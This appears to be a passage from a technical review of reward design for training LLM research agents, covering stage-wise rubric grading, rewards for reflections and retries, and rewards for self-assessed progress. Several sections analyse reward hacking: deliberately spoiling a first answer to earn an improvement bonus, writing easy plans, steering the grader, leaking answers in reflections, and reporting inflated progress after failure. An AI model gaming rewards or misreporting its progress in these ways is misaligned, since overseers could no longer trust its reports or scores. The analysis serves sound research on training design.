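The grader reads all eight rollouts for a question before completing its rubric. For each stage, it writes a few criteria that separate the better rollouts from the worse ones. This extends a method from DR Tulu, an open research agent from 2025 whose grader developed criteria for final answers only. If some of the river rollouts found monitoring data and others relied on news reports, the grader might add a Research-stage criterion about monitoring data. Its instructions forbid criteria that only check for tags or that reward following a bad plan.

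The grader then scores each rollout separately. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and gets a score of 0, 1 or 2. Some criteria describe flaws, and for these the scale is reversed, so avoiding the flaw completely earns 2 points. Suppose the Research stage has two criteria. The first requires monitoring data and has a weight of 3. The agent partly meets it and gets 1 point out of 2. The second describes a flaw, relying on a single source, and has a weight of 2. The agent avoids it completely and gets 2 out of 2. The stage score is the weighted average, (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.7.

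The criteria change as the agent improves. When a question comes up again, the grader compares the new rollouts and can add criteria. If a stage has too many criteria, the system drops the ones on which the rollouts differed least. Dropping them has little effect at the time, because a criterion that every rollout meets does not change the advantages.

This approach can miss mistakes that all eight rollouts share. If every river report relies on the same outdated study, comparing the reports is unlikely to expose the problem. Shared mistakes are probably common, because the rollouts all come from the same model. Permanent criteria from the training data partly guard against this, but only in the Answer stage.

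### Credit for later stages

RubricEM gives each stage its own advantage. A stage gets credit for its own score and also for the scores of the stages that follow, because a good plan should lead to better research and a better report. Li and colleagues chose these weights:

| Stage getting the credit | Plan score | Research score | Review score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
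| Research | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Review | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

For example, the Plan stage's return is its own score, plus 0.4 times the Research score, 0.6 times the Review score and 0.8 times the Answer score. The method then uses GRPO's formula to compare this return with the Plan returns of the other rollouts, and does the same for each other stage.

The example below is invented and uses a group of four rollouts instead of eight. In rollout 2, the agent plans and searches well but writes a poor report. Each cell shows the grader's score followed by the resulting advantage.

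| Rollout | Plan | Research | Review | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → +0.90 | 0.6 → +1.28 | 0.6 → +1.60 | 0.9 → +1.65 |
| 2 | 0.9 → +0.96 | 0.8 → +0.54 | 0.5 → −0.40 | 0.4 → −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 → −0.42 | 0.4 → −0.45 | 0.5 → −0.08 | 0.5 → −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.4 → −1.45 | 0.3 → −1.37 | 0.4 → −1.12 | 0.3 → −0.99 |

With a single reward for the report, rollout 2 would get −0.55 at every step. Instead, training makes its plan and searches more likely and its poor report less likely.

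The credit is still approximate. Rollout 1's plan is mediocre and scores the same as rollout 3's, but it earns +0.90 because the rest of the rollout went well. Later stages account for almost two thirds of the total weight in the Plan stage's credit, and the method doesn't check whether the plan contributed to their success. Li and colleagues also prove that stage credit beats spreading the final score over the whole rollout if the grader's errors are small enough, but the proof doesn't establish whether they are.

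### Scoring lessons by their expected usefulness

RubricEM also trains the agent to write reflections. For each new question, the system picks one of the eight rollouts at random. The model that did the research reads the question and this rollout, then writes eight alternative reflections. Each consists of a rubric for future attempts and up to four short lessons.

Gemini 3 Flash scores the reflections, this time with different instructions and more information than their author had. It is given the criteria for the original rollout, the scores and the reasons for them. Accurate diagnosis of what went right and wrong counts for 40% of the score, specific advice for 30%, and usefulness for other questions for 30%. In the river example, "look for monitoring data before reading news coverage" is specific advice, unlike "be more thorough". A reflection with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.4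 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.74. The instructions also say to judge the reflection separately from the rollout, so a precise account of a failure can score well.

GRPO compares the eight reflections and trains the model on all of them. The best one with a valid format goes into a store. When the agent meets a new question, it gets the stored reflections from the two most similar earlier questions. Each question comes up again three training steps later, and the agent then gets the reflection from its first round of attempts at that question.

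The score is therefore the grader's prediction of whether a lesson will be useful. The system never compares this prediction with what happens when the agent uses the lesson, so a lesson that sounds perceptive but doesn't help would keep its high reward. The repeated questions would have made the comparison possible, but Li and colleagues use them only to give the agent practice with its own advice.

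### What the graders see

The graders in MaR and RubricEM differ most in what they can compare the agent's work with.

| Score | Material for the grader | Reference fixed before the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| MaR, knowledge | The model's list and lookback | GPT-5.1's list of knowledge units |
| MaR, plan-following | The plan and the final answer | None |
| MaR, correctness | The final answer | The reference answer |
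| RubricEM, Plan, Research and Review | The whole rollout | None, except criteria kept from earlier rounds |
| RubricEM, Answer | The whole rollout | Permanent criteria from the training data, alongside the grader's own |
| RubricEM, reflections | The rollout, its scores and the reasons for them | None of its own |

MaR's grader produces all five values in one response, with the reference answer in the same prompt. It is instructed to use the reference answer only to judge correctness, but a language model may not keep the judgements separate, and a wrong answer could lower the score it gives the plan.

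MaR and RubricEM also differ in whether they score the agent against its own standards. MaR's plan-following score measures the model against its own plan, so the model can make the test easier by writing an easier plan. In RubricEM, the agent writes a rubric to guide its work, but the grader's instructions forbid using that rubric as the scoring standard. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting easy standards, and it shouldn't lose anything by abandoning a weak plan when the evidence changes. This suits research much better, because the first plan is often wrong.

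The separation isn't complete, because the grader may read the agents' rubrics for ideas when it writes its own. Li and colleagues see this as a benefit, since a good planning rubric can draw attention to something the grader would have missed. But it also gives the agent some influence over how it is graded. If most of the eight planning rubrics emphasise the same point, the grader could adopt that point as a criterion whether or not it deserves to be one.

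RubricEM also relies heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes the criteria and scores both the stages and the reflections. It also runs the agent's main search tool, which returns the model's summaries of Google results. The grader can compare a report with the search results in the rollout, but it does not run its own searches while scoring. If a summary contains a plausible mistake, the same model may well accept it again when grading.

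A grader that sees a good final report might score the plan behind it too generously. Li and colleagues tested for this bias by scoring the first three stages of 265 rollouts, taken from three points in training, both with and without the final report. The two scores were identical for 89.9% of the 2,045 individual judgements, and their correlation was 0.876. Agreement was about the same for all three stages.

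This is reassuring about hindsight, but the test measures whether the scores are stable, not whether they are accurate, since a grader could make the same mistake both times. The test also reused criteria that the grader had written after reading complete rollouts, including the reports. If the grader had noticed which reports were good and then based its criteria on something it could praise in their plans, hiding the reports during scoring wouldn't undo that.

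### How well the research agent performs

Li and colleagues tested RubricEM on four benchmarks that call for long answers, covering medical questions (HealthBench), scientific questions (ResearchQA) and open research tasks (DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics). Language models grade the answers on all four, using criteria separate from those used in training. The agent had no access to stored reflections during these tests.

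| System | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 24.5 | 58.4 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 33.9 |
| RubricEM after imitation | 39.0 | 71.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 49.2 |
| RubricEM after reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 74.5 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 55.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 59.7 | 59.9 |

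Imitation added 15.3 points and reinforcement learning added 6.3. But reinforcement learning helped on every benchmark, including HealthBench and ResearchQA, where the graders are OpenAI models, so the agent can't have made those gains just by learning what Gemini scores highly. The agent also got better at questions with short answers, although this phase of training used only questions with long answers. Its average on four short-answer benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 73.5, mostly because its score on DeepSearchQA, a difficult search benchmark, rose from 37.0 to 53.0.

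The lead over DR Tulu is less informative. It comes entirely from DeepResearch Bench, which has a Gemini grader, and ResearchRubrics. On the two benchmarks with OpenAI graders, the systems are nearly level. The two systems also use different search tools and learned from different teacher models. The search tool alone could make a large difference. On the short-answer benchmarks, untrained Qwen3-8B with RubricEM's search averaged 50.8, while the fully trained DR Tulu averaged 49.0.

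The controlled experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting model for 600 steps each, with the same search tool and grader. The first was graded only on its final answer, as in DR Tulu. The second added stage scores, the third added reflections, and the fourth, the full system, added both. Stage scores and reflections each raised the average score over four sets of 100 questions, and the full system did best.

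These results suggest that both additions help, but they don't show why. The version with stage scores also assigns credit by stage, so the benefit could come from judging plans and searches, from crediting stages separately, or from both. The version with reflections trains the model to write them and also puts earlier reflections into its prompts. Li and colleagues suspect that the reflections led to better rollouts to learn from. Each version was run only once, for about eight days on 16 high-end processors, so small differences between them could be noise. The versions had equal budgets for research rollouts, but writing and scoring reflections took extra computation.

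Part of RubricEM's advantage comes from its four-stage format rather than its rewards. Li and colleagues trained one model to imitate this format and another to imitate a looser format in the style of ReAct. The four-stage model did better, and it also gained more from later reinforcement learning with a grader that scored only the answer. Prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro to work in four stages, without any training, also improved its score on DeepResearch Bench.

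A final experiment tested whether stored reflections help a trained agent. On the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, the full version of RubricEM improved when it could read either reflections on similar questions or a reflection on its own earlier attempt. The version trained with a grader that scored only the answer didn't improve with reflections, even though Li and colleagues tried two sources of reflections on similar questions and reported the better result. The benefit therefore depends on training, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons. The full version had learned to write reflections that the grader rated highly, and it had also spent hundreds of training steps with reflections in its prompt.

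## Reflections rewarded by the next attempt

RubricEM's grader only predicts whether a lesson will be useful, but the agent's next attempt can test it directly. If the reward for a reflection depends on that attempt, a program that checks for success can replace the grader.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. A model attempts a task. If it fails, it receives a prompt to explain what went wrong, then tries again with the explanation in the conversation. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the reflection. All other tokens, including those of the correct second answer, get an advantage of zero. Bensal and colleagues chose this because they want the model to get better at reflecting in general, rather than at one kind of task.

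In rollout 3 of the apple task, the agent carried the apple to the side table cold. Suppose the agent normally succeeds 1 time in 4, and it writes four alternative reflections on this failure. One reflection tells it to use the microwave before going to the side table, which raises its success rate to 3 in 4. The other three only tell it to be more careful, which changes nothing. The agent retries once with each reflection, and GRPO compares the results:

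| Reflection | Chance of success | Result of the retry | Advantage of the reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the microwave first | 3 in 4 | Success | +1.73 |
| Be more careful (three versions) | 1 in 4 | Failure | −0.58 each |

Training makes the specific advice more likely and the vague advice less likely, although no grader has read either.

Bensal and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In function calling, the model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters, and the result must match a reference exactly. In Countdown, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives percent accuracy for some of these models and for much larger models without this training.

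| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after reflection | Trained, first try | Trained, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-72B | 73.7 | 76.6 | – | – |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
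| Countdown, Qwen2.5-72B | 45.2 | 49.9 | – | – |

With a second try, the trained 7-billion-parameter models slightly outperform untrained models ten times their size. But most of the improvement comes on the first try, before the model has reflected. Averaged over the four models trained on function calling, first-try accuracy rose by 7.8 points. Reflecting and retrying added 3.5 points before training and 4.7 after. On Countdown, first-try accuracy rose by 12.3 points, and the benefit of a retry grew from 4.8 to 8.6 points.

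Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improves reasoning in general. That may be right, but they didn't train a comparison model with ordinary GRPO on the same problems, so it's unclear whether rewarding reflections works better than rewarding right answers. The method also needs a model that can already do the task some of the time. Llama-3.2-3B never learned to correct itself on function calling, and models with about a billion parameters or fewer were too weak to be worth training.

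### Why a model may learn not to correct itself

Rewarding the second answer directly can produce a model that hardly ever changes its answer, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the model can earn this reward equally well by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to give its best answer straight away and then repeat it. Training on examples of corrections had a similar result, with the added problem that the mistakes in the examples differed from the model's own.

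SCoRe trains a model to correct its own answers in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more reward only by revising. The second stage trains both answers together and gives extra reward for improvement from the first to the second.

A bonus for progress can reward a model for making its first answer worse. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and improving from wrong to right earns a bonus of 2. Two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a deliberate mistake followed by a right answer earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Keeping the first answer close to the original model's prevents this, but the constraint can make training collapse in small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports such a collapse, with the reward falling to zero,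 and attributes it to the models' limited ability to correct themselves. A model with prior supervised training did not collapse under the same kind of constraint.

Bensal and colleagues collected failures from the untrained model in advance to save computation. This also removes the incentive to spoil the first attempt, because the model in training doesn't make one. *R3L* (2026), which also has agents reflect and retry, addresses the related problem of correction skills fading during training by adding supervised training on corrections that a checker has confirmed.

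### Credit across attempts in LaMer

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method that rewards an agent's whole series of attempts at a task. LaMer is a form of meta reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, each from the same starting position, and stops when it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection and a new plan, and it can read its earlier attempts and reflections when it tries again.

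The reflection gets credit for the reward of the next attempt. The attempts themselves also get credit for what comes later. Leaving aside a discount within each attempt, the formula is:

credit for an attempt = its own reward + γ × the next attempt's reward + γ² × the reward of the one after

Jiang and colleagues usually set γ to 0.6. When the agent delivers the apple cold, that attempt earns nothing by itself, but it gets 0.6 if the retry succeeds. A reflection that raises the retry's chance of success from 1 in 4 to 3 in 4 therefore raises the failed attempt's average credit from 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

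The value of γ determines how much immediate success the agent should give up for information. Suppose it has two attempts and two strategies. If it follows its usual routine, it succeeds 25% of the time on each attempt. If it explores the kitchen first, it succeeds only 10% of the time on the first attempt but 75% of the time on the second.

| γ | Value of the usual routine | Value of exploring first |
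|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.36 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.51 |

A success now is worth more than the same success later, so failing on purpose does not in itself increase the total reward. But a worse first attempt can increase it by making the next attempt much better. Jiang and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. MineSweeper, where the player has to locate hidden mines, benefited from a larger value such as 0.9.

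LaMer used GiGPO for its updates, so GiGPO with independent attempts is the natural baseline. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 24 rollouts per task. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | GiGPO with reflections, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
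| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the version of GiGPO that could also read its earlier attempts and reflections. LaMer beats it by 8 to 15 points, so the training taught the agent to use a retry rather than merely giving it more information. LaMer's first attempt was worse, by 7.9 points in MineSweeper and 5.6 points in WebShop, so ordinary training was better on these two tasks for an agent that gets only one chance. But with Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer also had the better first attempt in both games tested.

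Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could read between attempts. It solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it could read only the record of earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it could read only the reflections. The corresponding figures were 69.5% and 80.5% in MineSweeper, and 89.3% and 92.8% in WebShop. This is good evidence that the written reflections are useful, since the record already contains the events they describe.

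### Search agents that don't know whether they were right

Unlike LaMer's agent, an agent that answers questions by searching usually can't tell when it has failed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents MR-Search, which is designed for this case. The agent searches Wikipedia, gives an answer, reflects, and then searches and answers again, for a fixed number of rounds. During training, a program checks every answer against the reference answer. In use, the agent gets no such feedback and has to decide whether to change its answer.

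MR-Search compares each answer with the answers that other series gave in the same round. It then adds up the differences from that round onwards, without a discount. Here is an invented series of three answers, of which the first is wrong and the other two are right:

| Round | Reward | Average of the other series | Difference | Credit, including later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
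| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Round 1 gets positive credit even though its answer was wrong, because its searches may have led to the later success. But it would get the same credit if the agent had ignored everything it found in round 1 and reached the right answer by starting over.

The main baseline is Search-R1, which trains on a single answer per question. Across seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 46.0% with MR-Search and 42.1% with Search-R1. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% with MR-Search and 34.7% with Search-R1. StepResearch, which uses external models to help reward individual search steps, averaged 43.4% with the larger model and 38.0% with the smaller one. MR-Search's lead over Search-R1 with the larger model may be less than 3.9 points, because Xiao and colleagues list Search-R1 at 43.5% elsewhere in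 their results.

Crediting each round for later answers as well as its own seems to be essential. The larger model's average fell to 43.8% when each round was rewarded only for its own answer. Extra computation at test time doesn't explain MR-Search's gains. Search-R1 improved only slightly when it could reflect and answer again, and MR-Search also beat a vote among several independent Search-R1 answers.

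Xiao and colleagues tried withholding reward from the first two rounds, which leaves the agent free to explore. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but fell on the other seven sets.

### Self-assessed progress and stored lessons in RetroAgent

In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes an estimate of how much of the task it completed, a prediction of whether it succeeded, and a lesson for similar tasks after each attempt. The method uses later attempts to decide which lessons are worth reading again.

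The estimate provides a numerical bonus:

bonus = estimated progress − best average success so far on this task, or 0 if this is negative

Suppose the agent's best group so far solved the apple task 1 time in 4. In rollout 2, the agent heats the apple but leaves it on the wrong table, which completes four of the six sub-goals. If it estimates its progress at 0.67, the attempt earns a bonus of 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. Once its best group has solved the task 3 times in 4, the same partial success earns nothing. The bonus goes to the attempt, not to the text of the estimate, so training doesn't directly reward generous estimates. It could still reward attempts that look more complete than they are.

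The system stores each lesson with an initial usefulness score of 0.5. The score rises when an attempt that used the lesson succeeds and falls when one fails. When choosing lessons for a new attempt, the system considers this score and how similar the tasks are, and gives some preference to lessons it has rarely tried. Only half of the rollouts get lessons.

In RetroAgent, a lesson's later success affects how often the agent reads the lesson, but doesn't earn the agent any reward for writing it. One version does train the reflections, but their reward depends on whether the agent correctly predicted its own success or failure. The formula multiplies that reward by the task reward, so if failure scores 0, correctly predicting a failure earns nothing.

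Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and averaged three runs. These are success rates in percent on a single attempt:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LaMer | 82.3 | 61.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| RetroAgent, untrained reflections | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
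| RetroAgent, trained reflections | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

About half of RetroAgent's 15.4-point gain over GRPO in WebShop comes from discounting rewards over the steps of an attempt, not from reflection. Discounting alone raised GRPO's success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%. Adding the progress bonus brought it to 79.7%, and adding the lessons instead brought it to 78.6%. Lessons chosen only by similarity seemed to do harm, with a success rate of 70.1%, although the runs varied widely.

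Training the reflections helped in WebShop, where success fell from 82.3% to 75.8% when the weight on the reflection reward was set to zero. But the benefit wasn't consistent across models and tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, trained reflections raised success in WebShop from 71.9% to 80.5% but lowered it in Sokoban from 39.1% to 24.5%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

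### Luck on the retry

In the apple example, a single retry per reflection leaves a 14% chance that the microwave advice fails while at least one vague reflection succeeds. Training then penalises the best reflection and rewards a useless one. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

Retries are also much more informative in some environments than in others. In *R3L*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better on its retry than on its first attempt 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld, but only 36.5% in WebShop. In most of the set-ups, retries brought almost no gain at the start of training, so there was little improvement to reward.

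Testing a reflection on many tasks at once can reduce the noise. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a model reads a batch of attempts and writes new instructions for the agent. The agent then repeats the whole batch with these instructions, and the reward is the average result. If the agent has a 3 in 4 chance of succeeding on each of 16 tasks, the standard deviation of this reward is 0.11, compared with 0.43 for a single retry.

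Luck also makes the test results harder to interpret, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any reflection. Bensal and colleagues don't report how often their models succeed when they retry without reflecting, so part of the gain they attribute to reflection could be chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that an agent trained with ordinary GRPO solved 66.9% of WebShop tasks on the first attempt but 97.1% within three. RetroAgent solved 99.0% within three, so its large first-attempt lead had almost disappeared.

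Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for GRPO in the same simulator, with 72.9% on the first attempt and 73.0% within three. The base models differed, but such a large gap between the two results suggests that the agent's attempts varied far more in one set-up than in the other. An agent that does nearly the same thing every time gains little from plain retries, so a method that changes its behaviour looks much better by comparison. LaMer's lead within three attempts may therefore depend partly on how repetitive its baselines were.

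### Reflections that contain the answer

When the retry is on the same task, the reflection most likely to be rewarded is one that contains the solution. For the Countdown problem above, the model could write that (4 × 23 − 73) × 4 = 76 and then copy this into its second attempt. This reflection would earn a high reward even though it contains no lesson for other problems. Rewarding it would also train the model to solve Countdown problems, since the solution is among the rewarded tokens. This could explain some of the improvement that Bensal and colleagues found on the first try. They report that reflections became shorter and more general after training, but they support this with a single example and leave transfer between tasks to future work.

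For agents, the equivalent is a reflection such as "the apple is on the second dining table", which is true and useful on the retry but worthless in another kitchen. This is partly intended in LaMer, where the agent is supposed to explore on one attempt and use what it found on the next. Whether such reflections help in practice depends on how often an agent gets to repeat a task under exactly the same conditions.

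Tests on new tasks give better evidence of a general skill. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of ALFWorld task and tested them on the other two. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involve cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involve moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many attempts the agents were allowed, which matters because LaMer's advantage elsewhere comes mostly from retries.

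Rewarding a reflection over a batch of tasks reduces the benefit of including specific answers, since each answer helps with only one task. The prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* also calls for instructions that will help with future tasks. But the reward still comes from repeating the old batch, so instructions that list several of its answers could score well. Testing each reflection on fresh tasks of the same kind would remove this incentive, but it would make the reward noisier because some tasks are harder than others.

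A reflection can be rewarded without being correct. Jiang and colleagues print a reflection in which a trained MineSweeper agent recommends a cell because it isn't next to any opened cell, then says it is next to a cell showing a 2. Only opened cells show numbers, so the two claims contradict each other. If the next attempt had succeeded anyway, the reflection would have received full credit.

### The cost of extra attempts

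Each retry has to wait for the attempt before it, so the attempts can't all run at the same time. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the same number of rollouts. Jiang and colleagues expect better scheduling to reduce the training time. In MR-Search, the agent has more text to read each round. Keeping only the previous round shortened the text but lowered accuracy on seven of the eight question sets. RetroAgent took longer to train than GRPO overall, but reached GRPO's best WebShop result in 32% to 46% less time.

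The environment also has to allow a second attempt. A simulator can put the apple back, but an agent can't unsend an email to a customer. There also has to be a way to tell whether the second attempt was better. Bensal and colleagues suggest using a larger model as the judge where no program can check the result. Xiao and colleagues did not test long written answers, because checking them reliably remains an open problem. Rewarding a reflection on the river pollution report by the quality of the next draft would therefore require a grader again.

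## Rewards for judging one's own progress and confidence

Retrying a task to find out whether a reflection was useful takes a lot of compute. An agent can also judge its own work during a single attempt, by estimating how much of the task it has completed or how likely it is to succeed. A program can check some of these estimates against the result without a second attempt or a grader, though estimates of progress are the hardest to check.

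### When progress estimates hurt

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, began with a pilot that involved no training. They gave DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1 the same 256 shopping tasks in WebShop. In one condition, before each action, the model estimated what percentage of the task it had completed, with a short explanation, and then read this estimate when choosing the action.

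In another condition, the model also saw examples whenever it made an estimate. To create them, each model completed separate training tasks, then reviewed its successful attempts and marked the progress at each point, knowing how the attempt had ended. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the percentages in these examples with random numbers and the explanations with invented ones. The table shows success rates in percent.

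| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimates | 57.4 | 42.8 |
| Estimates without examples | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| Estimates with hindsight examples | 59.6 | 47.3 |
| Estimates with randomised examples | 57.8 | 45.3 |

Simply asking for an estimate lowered success for both models. In one case, one model estimated 80% because it thought it had already selected a colour that was only available to select. With hindsight examples, it described the same situation correctly and estimated 45%. A second control, which gave the model random percentages to justify in place of its own estimates, also lowered success.

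The benefit of hindsight is less certain. More than half of GPT-5.1's gain remained when the numbers in the examples were random, so much of it probably came from seeing other shopping tasks. The real annotations added about 2 points for each model, or about five tasks out of 256. The estimates also drew on different information, since the model read the whole history of the attempt, including its earlier estimates, when it had no examples, but only the task and the current page when it had them. Among smaller models, hindsight examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 14.1% to 23.8% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter version from 12.5% to 10.6%.

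### How RePro rewards progress

In RePro, the training method that Ma and colleagues built on this pilot, the agent writes an estimate of its progress at each step while acting. After the attempt, it reads the record, its earlier estimates and the final result, and reassesses every step. According to the prompt, the first value should be near 0, the last should be near 100 after a success, and values should generally not fall.

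Three formulas turn the estimates into rewards, with percentages written as numbers from 0 to 1:

progress reward for a step = 0.1 × (reassessment at the next step − reassessment at this step)

agreement reward for a step = (0.2 ÷ number of steps) × (1 − gap between the two estimates)

correlation reward for the attempt = 0.3 × correlation between the two series of estimates

The agent also gains 0.1 if its reassessment has a valid format and loses 0.1 if not. A further deduction encourages the agent to start its original estimates near 0 and, when it succeeds, to end them near 1. The deduction is 0.2 times the distance of those estimates from these values.

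The prompt includes an example in which an agent buys a wireless mouse for under 20 dollars. The original estimates in the table come from that example, but the reassessment is invented.

| Step | Original estimate | Reassessment | Progress reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a mouse | 10% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Open a product page | 35% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Add it to the cart | 70% | 80% | 0.02 | 0.045 |
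| Buy it | 90% | 100% | 0 | 0.045 |

The progress rewards total 0.10, a sum that depends only on the first and last reassessments. The agreement rewards total 0.18, and the two series are almost perfectly correlated, which adds 0.30. With 0.10 for the format and a deduction of 0.04, the agent earns about 0.64 on top of its reward for buying the right mouse. RePro then compares actions taken in the same situation, as GiGPO does, so a step followed by a large rise can earn more credit than one followed by no change.

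The agent supplies both sets of numbers, and nothing else measures its progress. An agent that fails but reports a steady rise from 0% to 100% both times earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. One that fails and honestly reports 0% throughout earns only 0.3, because a flat series earns no reward for rising or for correlation.

RePro has some protection against this. The agent already knows that it failed when it reassesses its estimates, and training uses only the text it wrote while acting, so the rewards don't directly reinforce a flattering reassessment. But the same model writes both estimates, so the reassessments can change as training changes the model. The agent also reads its original estimates before reassessing them, so some of the agreement could come from copying.

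### What RePro improved

Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues trained the agent to imitate successful attempts, with reassessments written by DeepSeek-V4. After this warm-up, the agent produced all its own estimates. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten late checkpoints (saved versions of the model). All rows use GiGPO, and all but the first also prompt the agent to estimate its progress.

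| Training | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 3B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | Sokoban, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 59.8 | 63.6 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| With progress prompt | 67.2 | 68.2 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 91.4 | 74.1 |
| With prompt and format penalty | 63.2 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 88.1 | 97.8 | 79.2 |
| With original estimates as rewards | 70.5 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
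| RePro | 76.1 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 81.6 |

RePro did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the larger model on ALFWorld, a simple penalty for badly formatted estimates worked just as well. Using the agent's original estimates directly as rewards was much riskier, since an agent can raise this kind of reward just by writing higher numbers. With this reward, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 65.6%, almost 19 points below training on the task reward alone.

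The WebShop gain for the smallest model held up over three training runs, with means of 76.2% for RePro and 65.8% for the progress prompt. The 7-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method. These are the best WebShop results of each version, in percent:

| Version | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress prompt, no warm-up | 73.4 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
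| Warm-up only | 0.0 | 28.5 | 61.7 |
| Warm-up, then GiGPO | 75.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| RePro without warm-up | Unstable | Unstable | 80.1 |
| RePro | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.4 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the warm-up accounts for 7 of the 11.7 points gained over the progress prompt. RePro's rewards then added 4.7 to 6.6 points at each model size. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test result inflates every version's score, so small differences in this table mean little.

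It is harder to tell whether the agents became better judges of their progress. With RePro, the 3-billion-parameter model rated its progress an average of 31.6 points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. The gap was 1.1 points for the model trained with the progress prompt. But Ma and colleagues compared RePro's reassessments, which the agent made after learning the result, with estimates the other agent made while acting. The larger gap could therefore come entirely from hindsight.

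They also say that progress has no objective ground truth in these tasks. That is largely true of shopping, but ALFWorld's simulator can report how many of the goal's conditions hold. Comparing the estimates with this number would at least partly check their accuracy.

### Why an honest estimate earns the most

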